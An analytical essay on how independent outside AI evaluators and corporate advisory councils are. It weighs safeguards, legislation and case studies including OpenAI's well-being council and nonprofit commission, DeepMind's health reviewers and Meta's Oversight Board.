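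Later work adds good evidence that companies try to steer the debate, but there is still much less evidence of how far they succeed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. Efforts to shape the public narrative were among the most common, and the companies' most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation. Zeerak Talat, one of the researchers, told Holyrood that the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence (*AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma*).

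### What distance costs

Critics who stay outside know less and make mistakes because of it. Nobody relying on public releases could have found the flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system. Labs can also easily dismiss uninformed critics. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds," and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Critics can try to focus on other questions, such as who should bear the risk, but some questions about AI safety are technical.

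People who keep their distance from AI labs have interests too. Evan DeRenzo, a bioethicist who billed a drug company by the hour, told Elliott that "objectivity is a myth" because everyone cares how their work turns out. Outside critics have donors, employers and readers, and a scholar known for attacking AI labs would risk losing their support by reporting that a lab had behaved well. Kalkar and colleagues all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in how society organises and pays for evaluation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about regulators. AI threatens the income of teachers, lawyers, media companies and many others, who could also try to sway a regulator.

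This is a fair warning against treating outsiders as neutral, but it doesn't make all interests equal. A lab controls the evidence its critics need, while a critic's donors usually do not. A profession with industry ties also does not judge those ties well. When a bioethics task force endorsed taking payment from drug companies, eight of its report's ten authors disclosed industry funding, according to The American Prospect's *Pill Pushovers* (2003).

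Defenders of corporate consulting also compare ethicists to auditors, who take their clients' money but stay honest to protect their reputations. Elliott rejected the comparison because outsiders can check whether an accountant overlooked false books, but nobody can tell whether an ethicist changed her mind for good reasons or for money. Among outside advisors to AI labs, his objection applies much more to ethics councils than to security evaluators. Another tester can try to reproduce a security flaw, so an evaluator who misses an obvious one risks embarrassment. A council that approves a doubtful product on ethical grounds runs little risk of anyone proving it wrong.

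The charge of ethics washing is weakened by how easily critics can bring it against almost any reform. If a lab ignores its advisors, critics can say they were decoration. If it follows them, critics can say it was buying goodwill on a small matter or heading off a law on a large one. Bietti warned of a matching error, "ethics bashing", which treats moral reasoning itself as a corporate trick. She concluded that the companies' ethics efforts were by and large wrong, but thought critics should argue that on moral grounds, case by case. Anyone who accuses a company of ethics washing should therefore be able to name a decision that would have changed their mind.

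### Which of the five can be tested

Selection is probably the easiest to check, because experts leave a published record. A researcher would not need the lab's cooperation to compare what its advisors wrote about the industry before their appointment with what similarly qualified people wrote.

If advisors depend on renewal, labs would probably drop harsh evaluators more often than mild ones, or evaluators would probably soften their reports when a renewal is near. The Hastings Center case came to light because Lilly put its reason in a letter. A lab can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason, so a count of known cases would miss many.

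A researcher could isolate the effect of familiarity by randomly assigning evaluators to spend time inside a lab or stay outside, then asking both groups to judge the same evidence. There are too few qualified evaluators for that to be practical yet, so the nearest substitute is experiments on conflicts of interest in other professions.

Researchers could use a survey to test whether an advisory council lends a company legitimacy. They could show two groups the same product announcement, mention the council to only one group, and ask both how much regulation the company needs. The results would show whether mentioning the council helps the company, but not whether the council's advice was good.

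Transluce has promised to publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined. That would let readers compare what Transluce asked to examine with what it was allowed to examine, but they would not learn about requests it never made because it expected a refusal.

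## The case that the terms matter more than the distance

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US regulator, work all year inside the country's largest banks. But the banks don't hire the examiners, set their pay, edit their findings or decide when they leave. People who hold the third view of outside advisors think terms like these protect an overseer's judgement better than distance does.

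On this view, an evaluator with a desk at a lab can be independent if the lab has no control over their appointment, pay, publications or removal. A professor who has never visited a lab may be less independent if their research depends on computing credits that the lab can cancel. Some of the best evidence against closeness fits this view. Eli Lilly could punish the Hastings Center because Lilly was a donor, whether or not people at the two organizations were friendly with each other.

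*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of this view. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of AI companies, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The paper proposes that auditors see a great deal of a lab's confidential material, under strict rules about who the auditors are and who pays them. Some of the contributors' employers would probably gain work if governments adopted the plan, but the paper openly describes how badly audits have gone in other industries.

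### The evaluators' own standard

METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings. They need enough time and computing power to follow up on what they find, and they decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. Their pay can't depend on the findings, and anyone who owns shares in the company being evaluated, or whose immediate family does, should not take part.

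SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, has described how it follows the standard. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes takes no payment, and its public reports state which. Companies see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the company's, so that readers see its findings in context.

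These are good rules for an evaluation that is already going ahead, but they don't help an evaluator whom the lab never invites or doesn't invite back. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues make this criticism in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), based on twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Evaluators who designed the tests without controlling the computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent.

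That result is less surprising than it sounds, because Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can continue its work without a provider's approval. But the definition is sensible, and most evaluators of frontier labs would not meet it. A lab could comply fully with AEF-1 and still decline to share its next model.

### Safeguards against financial pressure

The simplest safeguard is to ban evaluators from owning shares in the lab. This removes their most obvious reason to be lenient, which is that a harsh report could lose them money. But many of the people who understand frontier models used to work at the labs and still hold shares, which they can't easily sell while the companies are private. Brundage and colleagues therefore apply the ban only to lead auditors and ask everyone else to disclose their holdings, so a recent lab employee could still do a narrow technical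 job as a subcontractor. They admit that a lead auditor could become a front for a conflicted subcontractor, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings.

A cap on the share of income an auditing firm can earn from any one client makes the firm less dependent on being rehired. In other fields the cap is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, according to Brundage and colleagues, who think frontier AI may need a higher one because it has so few companies. If a firm worked only for frontier labs and each paid the same amount, it would need seven clients to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%. The firm could also take on clients outside frontier AI, but its staff would then have less time for the work that most needs them. A cap on fees also wouldn't reduce the dependence of an evaluator like METR, which charges labs nothing but needs access to their models.

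Pooled funding goes further because it can prevent a lab from choosing its evaluator or paying it directly. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and that a separate administrator assign and pay the evaluators. Companies and evaluators would have no role in governing the fund. Part of the money would go to retesting and replication, which the funders and original evaluators could not veto.

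This design is meant to avoid the problem with credit ratings before 2008. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. American banks and nuclear plants already pay most of the cost of their own supervision, but through fees that their regulators set.

A compulsory pooled fund needs a law, and a voluntary one still depends on its funders' goodwill. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board. The trust holds the members' contracts, and no one can end one early without the trustees' consent, so Meta can't fire a member over a ruling it dislikes. But the board will run out of money if Meta stops topping up the trust. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the labs start a fund through the Frontier Model Forum, their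 industry body. That would be quicker than waiting for a law, but it would let the labs shape the fund from the start.

Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay for audits, since insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. They don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, apart from a few studies such as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. They wanted progress by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, the most prominent new payment to an evaluator is Anthropic's to Accenture, and they had hoped to move away from labs paying their own evaluators.

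### Safeguards on the evaluators themselves

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt and the weakest. It lets readers allow for a conflict of interest but doesn't prevent one. Before accepting a client and every year afterwards, American audit firms must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence. Charnock and colleagues think disclosure is particularly important in AI because the field is too small to exclude everyone with a past connection to a lab. Even with disclosure, readers may not know how much to discount a finding. METR disclosed its staff's social ties to lab employees, and people still disagree about whether those ties matter.

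Rotation, in which different people carry out successive assessments, limits how familiar any evaluator becomes with the lab's staff. But each new evaluator has to learn the lab's systems, and the most valuable findings so far have come from people who knew those systems well. Rotation also requires more qualified evaluators than the field may have. When an organisation can't rotate its evaluators, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who don't work at the lab periodically review the findings. That is probably the better option for now, although reviewers who share the evaluator's office and worldview may not notice much.

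A cooling-off period stops evaluators from joining a lab they assessed, or one of its competitors, for a set time afterwards. Evaluators may be hoping for a job at a lab, and a ban on owning shares doesn't address that kind of dependence. The rule limits evaluators' job options, since the labs are the obvious next employers for people with their skills. Brundage and colleagues also want people leaving a lab to wait before they audit it. A long wait would keep out many of the people best able to do the audits.

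### Safeguards on what evaluators can see, say and do next

Access rights agreed in advance limit a lab's power to set the questions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs grant relevant access by default and give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal. Brundage and colleagues, borrowing from financial auditing, recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion from an unjustified refusal. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a lab couldn't pass by withholding documents. These terms would mean more security work for the lab and arguments over which requests are necessary.

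If the outside evaluator has editorial control and the lab can redact only on narrow grounds, the lab cannot soften the report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting companies remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The weak point is the exception for commercially sensitive material, since almost any bad news about a product could affect sales. The evaluator can limit the damage by stating whether the redactions affect the conclusions, and an arbitrator could settle disputes. The main drawbacks are delay and the loss of some evidence that readers would need to check the findings. An exit clause that lets the lab block publication would defeat the safeguard.

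Charnock and colleagues want these reports at least quarterly. They also want each lab to publish which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it is declining the others. Anyone could then count how many recommendations a lab followed, which is impossible when the advice is private.

A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Evaluators usually have far less money than the labs, so without this protection they may soften a report, avoid a line of inquiry or refuse to assess the riskiest systems because they can't afford a lawsuit. Deciding where protection should stop is difficult, because covering careless work would remove a good reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues would therefore make protection conditional on following established practice.

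Escalation rules set out who hears about a serious finding if the lab doesn't act on it. They do little to protect an evaluator's judgement, but they make the evaluator harder to ignore. In March 2026 Anthropic fixed a gap in its monitoring within 24 hours of METR finding it, and METR's report describes no formal escalation procedure. An easy fix doesn't need one, but a finding that would delay a product might. Charnock and colleagues recommend going first to a senior employee responsible for safety, who may have reasons to play a problem down, and then to the board or another oversight body. They would later add a government body as a last resort, though they expect this to make companies less willing to take part.

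These safeguards strengthen the objection that an advisor's name helps the company whatever the advice, because an evaluator's name is worth more when the terms are secure. Supporters of the third view can reply that the company would then have earned the credibility. That reply holds for an evaluator who publishes unfavourable findings, but not for an ethicist who advises in private.

### How inspectors and auditors have fared

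Other industries have used such terms for decades, with mixed results. The closest parallel to an evaluator hired by a lab is a financial auditor. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped design, for a client it could not easily afford to lose. Congress responded by restricting the other services auditors could sell to their clients and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

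Companies still choose and pay their auditors, however. Brundage and colleagues cite the German payments company Wirecard as another case in which reliance on large clients distorted an auditor's incentives. The board's inspectors have also repeatedly complained of lax, box-ticking audits that may miss deeper problems. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

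Aviation offers a case with worse terms. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees act as its representatives, and Boeing itself came to certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. The representatives worked very close to the aircraft, but their employer was the company they were checking. In internal surveys, 39% of them perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Like Enron, the case supports the view that terms matter.

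Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners are the harder test, because their terms are close to what the third view recommends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant, and the OCC keeps a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The companies have no say over the inspectors' or examiners' jobs.

Both regimes have still failed. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, although the commission had resident inspectors there. Commission staff had wanted the plant shut for checks by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The commission's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced that decision. At Wells Fargo, employees opened large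 numbers of accounts without customers' permission. In 2010 the OCC's examiners questioned an executive there about 700 whistleblower complaints, but the OCC didn't fine the bank over the practice until 2016. Its own review concluded that it had failed to act in time.

In both cases officials knew enough to be worried, but the inspectors' agency acted slowly. Good terms can keep a company from silencing an overseer, but they can't make the overseer's superiors act. Familiarity may also have contributed, since an agency that deals with the same few companies for decades can come to see problems as the companies do. Neither case shows that distance would have helped, because people outside the plant or the bank knew even less.

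Such a regime is also harder to copy at AI labs than at banks or reactors, partly because a lab's systems may change within a week, while a reactor changes slowly. Government agencies also struggle to match private salaries, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision to government inspectors.

### What the law requires

American lawmakers have begun to write parts of this into law. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the bills as of October 2026, and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) gives the terms of the two that California's governor signed on 9 September.

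| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | The state designates qualified evaluators; developers need not use them |
| California AB 1405 | Law | The state sets up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may do audits needed for compliance with state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers must retain a competent, financially independent auditor every year from 2028 |
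| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Under a pilot, the state picks up to five organisations to assess AI systems |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law since April 2026 | A state commission studies whether such evaluators would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Evaluators could apply for a voluntary state licence |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Federally licensed evaluators would audit frontier models twice a year |
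| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Very large developers would undergo an assessment every six months by licensed evaluators |

Of these states, only Illinois requires labs to be audited, and even there the developer hires the auditor. Requiring auditors to be financially independent partly addresses the problem of pay, but a lab that dislikes one auditor's report may be able to hire another the next year, as banks did with rating agencies. Connecticut instead lets companies that pass an assessment use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. This incentive could attract companies to weak evaluators as easily as to strong ones, so a lot depends on which organisations the state picks.

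The federal proposals would put the national government in charge of licensing evaluators. The Great American AI Act would also override some state AI laws and give evaluators immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, a much broader safe harbour than Brundage and colleagues propose. Supporters of the FRONTIER AI Act will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before a new Congress begins in January 2027.

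The EU Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to use independent evaluators if they can find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself, with access through APIs and further technical means, including source code. A draft rule would extend this access to model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that a company gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which welcomed the rule in an April comment. If the Commission adopts the rule and uses it, its evaluators would have the same access as a lab's employees without needing an invitation. No American state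 law on the list gives anyone such access.

### Whether companies would accept such terms

One objection is that labs won't volunteer for any of this. Their own safety policies promise outside evaluation "as appropriate" or when feasible, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues concede that detailed public reports, unannounced visits and escalation to government would each make companies less willing to take part. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both California laws, even though they are mild. An evaluator who insists on every safeguard may get no access, and supporters of working closely with the labs would say that partial access on poor terms is better than none.

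The labs have conceded more than this objection implies. Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and his limits on redaction are close to what independent evaluators ask for. The heads of Microsoft and xAI have expressed general support. But such promises are easy to keep until an evaluator reports something that would delay a release, and a lab can withdraw a unilateral promise on its own.

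A lab may accept a rule that binds everyone even if it would not adopt the rule alone. If only one company submits to audits, it faces delays and bad headlines that its rivals avoid, and a law that applies to all of them removes that disadvantage. Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both California laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. That fits the argument, although a company might also want a single national rule to avoid dealing with many state ones.

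Customers and insurers could put some pressure on labs before any law does. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy, and that insurers charge less to companies that pass. But in their own example of consumer product testing, retailers and insurers persuaded many manufacturers to have products tested, and it often took regulation to bring in the rest. The third view therefore relies on people outside the labs to secure the terms that let people inside be independent.

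On four disputed points, the three views predict different things:

| Disputed point | Work closely with the labs | Keep a distance | Get the terms right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies follow advice? | Often, if it comes early and from people they trust | Mainly when it is cheap or suits them already | More often when they must answer it publicly or a board or regulator can act on it |
| Does closeness alter judgement? | Little; advisors with access still criticise | Yes, even when they take no money and notice no change | Mostly through pay, renewal and job prospects, so secure terms remove much of the effect |
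| Do insiders learn what outsiders cannot? | Yes, especially about models that labs use internally | Sometimes, but the company limits what they see and can tell | Yes, and the public benefits if access and publication rights are fixed in advance |
| Does change come from inside or from public pressure? | Mostly from inside, before a decision is final | Mostly from laws, press coverage and campaigns | Public pressure secures the terms, and insiders then find the specific problems to fix |

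## Advisory councils and whether their advice was followed

Advisory councils mostly make the news when they fail. Google's AI ethics council collapsed soon after it was announced in 2019, and most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned in 2022 over a planned drone. Advice that a company follows privately usually goes unreported, so judging councils by news coverage would make them look less useful than they are.

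Companies' own statements can overstate their advisors' influence, because a company can thank its advisors for something it was going to do anyway. When OpenAI introduced its well-being council, it wrote that some members had already helped it decide which parental controls to build first, and that their feedback had shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. That is probably true, but a change of tone is about the easiest advice for a company to follow.

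Judging whether a council had influence requires knowing what it recommended, what the company decided, and what else could explain the decision. The last is usually the hardest to establish. Timing helps a little, since a company that changes course before any scandal is more likely to have listened to its advisors than one that changes course afterwards. A company's response to advice it didn't want is also better evidence of the council's influence than its response to advice that suited it.

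A New York Times article, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, shows that a simple match between advice and action can be misleading. OpenAI and a lab at MIT studied heavy users of ChatGPT and published troubling findings in March 2025. OpenAI's safety researchers said the study had produced the idea of nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. OpenAI returned to the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. A tally of suggestions and features would count the break reminders now in ChatGPT as research that OpenAI acted on, but the timing suggests that the reports of harm mattered more.

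### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI began in October 2025 with eight members, most of whom study technology and mental health. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists them as David Bickham, Mathilde Cerioli, Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, Sara Johansen, David Mohr, Andrew Przybylski and Robert Ross. Ross came from health philanthropy, and the others came from universities, a children's hospital and a nonprofit concerned with children and AI. Their job was to advise OpenAI, ask it questions and help define healthy interactions with AI.

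The choice of members drew immediate criticism. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reported that no member specialized in suicide prevention and that the first meeting focused on AI's benefits. It also quoted De Choudhury as saying that for people without human connection, a one-sided bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all." This gives some grounds for suspecting that OpenAI picked sympathetic experts.

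Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The Decoder, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the post surprised his employees, so the council is unlikely to have had any say in it. OpenAI planned to launch the feature, later known as adult mode, in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

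In January OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, and every member opposed it. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after growing attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach." By then OpenAI had told the council that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

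In early March OpenAI delayed the launch again. A spokesperson told Android Authority (2026) that the company wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", including making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature with no date for its return (summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). OpenAI said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision.

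There are plenty of other explanations for the retreat:

- OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages had at one point taken minors for adults about 12% of the time. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that could have let in about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.
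- Engineers struggled to make models write explicit material after training them to avoid it. When they used data with sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.
- Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside."
- OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just listed them among the main risks to its business.
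- The company was cutting back on consumer products generally. It shut down Sora, its video generator, in the same week, and TechSpot noted that it gave the same reason for both decisions.

Employees had also objected to the plan for adult mode. One senior critic, Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, left OpenAI in disputed circumstances before the launch. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax* treated the timing as a warning sign, but the dispute makes it hard to know whether the departure was related to adult mode.

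The council's opposition probably wasn't decisive. OpenAI heard it in January and carried on, and the investors' objection and the engineering trouble would both have been good reasons to stop even without the council. The best evidence that the council had some influence is that OpenAI cited research on emotional attachment in late March. Emotional attachment was the council's first objection, and investors worried about the brand wouldn't have needed research on it. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because the lawsuits concerned similar harms.

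The council may also have had an effect that OpenAI did not intend. Somebody told the Wall Street Journal about the January briefing, and the newspaper published the story after the early-March delay but before OpenAI shelved the feature. Headlines repeated the "sexy suicide coach" line. If the members' views influenced OpenAI at that point, they did so partly through the press, and would have had less effect if the council's discussions had stayed private.

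As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not launched adult mode. In September, ChatGPT was still refusing explicit requests and OpenAI had not cancelled the idea, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). In August, the company began moving every user it identifies as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This partly addresses the council's concern about minors, but OpenAI had several other reasons to do it, including the lawsuits.

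By June 2026 the council had shrunk to six members on OpenAI's page, which no longer listed Johansen or Przybylski and did not explain why. By August Johansen was OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). Johansen had joined in the council's objection, and may well have more influence on the company's policy in this job than on the council. But if advisors can expect jobs like this, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The unanimous vote suggests that this council was not holding back.

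### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

OpenAI had tried a different kind of advisory body earlier in 2025. It wanted to restructure so that its nonprofit would no longer control its business, and it needed approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who oversees the state's charities. In April a group of nonprofits and labour organisations petitioned Bonta to stop the plan. About a week later, OpenAI named a commission to advise on the nonprofit's future.

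The commission's members were Dolores Huerta, the labour organiser; Monica Lozano, a foundation president who also sat on Apple's board; Jack Oliver, a lawyer; and Robert Ross, who joined the well-being council six months later. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, led the work. Goldman (2025) suggested in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* that the commission was only partly about philanthropy and could help OpenAI look committed to its charitable mission while Bonta was deciding. OpenAI had to restructure by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion funding round.

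The commission tried to protect its independence. Zingale told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that it chose not to deal with Altman at all. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) wrote that it had initiated every engagement itself and had "unfettered access" to OpenAI's most senior researchers. Over three months it consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations. Its letter to the board also said that time spent with OpenAI's people had convinced the members that the company's commitment to its mission "runs deep." Critics who worry that close contact sways advisors might see this as an example, though the members may have been right about the researchers they met.

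The commission's report came out on 17 July 2025. The commission said a nonprofit should continue to control OpenAI because the technology was too consequential for a corporation to govern alone. It asked OpenAI to give the nonprofit substantial resources immediately and to start with fast emergency grants to community groups. It also recommended spending on AI literacy and on closing economic gaps. Another recommendation was to require that a human lead the nonprofit, which Zingale said was a serious proposal. The advice was not binding. In OpenAI's official reply, the board thanked the commission for its "valuable input" but did not name any recommendation it would adopt.

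OpenAI's final position on control was close to what the commission wanted, but the company had already announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control. It attributed that decision to conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The commission had started work by then, so its members could have been among those civic leaders. But the commission could only give advice, so a much better explanation is the attorneys general, who could have blocked the restructuring.

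The grants are more likely to reflect the commission's influence. The day after the commission published its report, *Toward a People-First Future in the Age of Intelligence*, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations, which it later called the People-First AI Fund. The fund was more than twice the $23 million in assets that OpenAI's nonprofit had reported in 2023. But OpenAI can't have designed the fund overnight, and it had a strong reason to give money to charities while seeking approval from a charity regulator.

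After completing its restructuring in October 2025, the renamed OpenAI Foundation initially committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI. The community fund was equal to 0.2% of that. The commission had mentioned health, but its main priorities were economic opportunity, literacy and giving ordinary people a say in how the nonprofit is run. OpenAI adopted the advice that was cheap and quick to carry out. It hasn't announced handing any decisions over to the public, which the commission had hoped it would do.

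### DeepMind's ethics board and health reviewers

Google agreed to set up an ethics board, at the founders' request, when it bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Google never published a list of members, and three years later the Guardian was still asking what had become of the board. Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes a 2015 meeting at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk attended, and at the end of that year he helped found OpenAI, a direct rival to DeepMind.

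DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more autonomy from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one, and that a council made up mostly of senior Google staff would review DeepMind's work instead. Because the original board worked in complete secrecy, outsiders don't know whether it gave any advice, let alone whether Google followed it.

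DeepMind ran its health division more openly. In 2016 it was building Streams, an app that warned hospital doctors about patients with kidney injuries, and the Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. Journalists and academics questioned whether the arrangement was legal. In July 2016 DeepMind Health appointed nine independent reviewers, chaired by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert and including Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet. DeepMind didn't pay the reviewers, but it gave them a budget, and they could publish their findings.

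DeepMind's reviewers published their first annual report in July 2017, two days after Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by sharing patient records as it did. The reviewers criticised the early agreement with the hospital as unclear and said DeepMind should have involved patients and the public sooner. A security audit they commissioned found only minor weaknesses. DeepMind accepted much of the criticism. But the regulator had reached a harsher conclusion on the main question and could require the hospital to change its practices.

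In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers wanted DeepMind Health to explain its business model and its relationship with Google's parent company, Alphabet. They also warned that DeepMind Health might gain monopoly power over its hospital customers. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It said the review panel had been designed for a British company and was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel ended.

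The reviewers' case is a good test of whether freedom to publish is enough. Their reports were critical, and DeepMind didn't suppress them or sack anyone for them. It made some of the smaller changes the reviewers asked for, such as being more open about its contracts. On the largest question, how far the health work should stay separate from Google, DeepMind's earlier assurances had led patients to expect separation, but it moved the team into Google and abolished the panel in the process. There's no evidence that it moved the team to get rid of the reviewers, and it had no reason to, because it didn't need their consent.

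### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which started hearing cases in 2020, provides the best record for judging whether a company follows advice. Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up, so the board isn't an ordinary advisory council. Its broader policy recommendations are only advice, but Meta has to answer each one in public, normally within 60 days. In 2022 Meta added $150 million to the trust that pays the members and protects them from dismissal.

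By its own count in late 2025, Meta's Oversight Board had made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta had carried out or made progress on about three quarters of them. No advisory council at an AI lab has a comparable figure. The board also separates the recommendations that published information shows Meta carried out from those that Meta only reports carrying out or describes as work it was already doing. The last category matters here because advisors haven't influenced a company that was already doing what they suggest.

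A case about an altered video of President Biden shows how hard it can be to tell whether advice changed a company's plans. In February 2024, Meta's Oversight Board called the company's policy on manipulated media incoherent because it covered videos made with AI but not those edited by other means. The board recommended that Meta label misleading videos instead of removing them. In April, Meta announced that it would do roughly that and credited the board. But the day after the board's decision, Meta had published its own plan to label AI-generated images from other companies' tools. The board probably pushed Meta further and faster, particularly on leaving videos up, though Meta was already moving towards labels.

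Recommendations that Meta refused are easier to interpret. In June 2023 the board urged it to suspend the accounts of Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, for six months over a video in which he threatened his opponents with violence. Meta took down the video, as it was required to, but declined to suspend the accounts. Suspending a head of government shortly before an election would have had much worse consequences for Meta than rewriting a policy, but a percentage of recommendations followed counts the two equally.

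The percentage also leaves out decisions that never reached the board. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained in April that Meta had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure. Meta made these changes on its own, and they probably affected more people than most of the recommendations it had adopted. The episode fits Elettra Bietti's earlier objection that the board would look after individual posts while Meta kept control of everything larger.

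Even so, the board has had some influence. Meta has changed rules, translated them into more languages and told users more about why it removed their posts, often after the board had asked repeatedly. An AI lab could adopt the same duty to reply publicly without giving its council binding power. If OpenAI had been under such a duty in January 2026, it would have had to publish the well-being council's objections to adult mode along with its reasons for going ahead.

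### Councils and consultations at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic set up several advisory councils in 2025. One consists of economists who advise on its research into AI's effects on work. Another, led by former Yale president Rick Levin, advises on higher education. A third advises on national security and the public sector, and includes former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester. The last two could help Anthropic win customers as well as make better decisions. Anthropic has published little about what any of the three has recommended, so outsiders can't easily check whether it followed their advice.

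Google DeepMind and Microsoft have relied more on committees of their own staff. Two DeepMind executives chair the council that reviews its projects against its AI principles, and Microsoft's Aether committee, which advises its leaders on responsible AI, draws on its researchers and engineers. Such committees may well change decisions, perhaps more often than outsiders do, because they see projects earlier. However, their members have careers at the company to think about.

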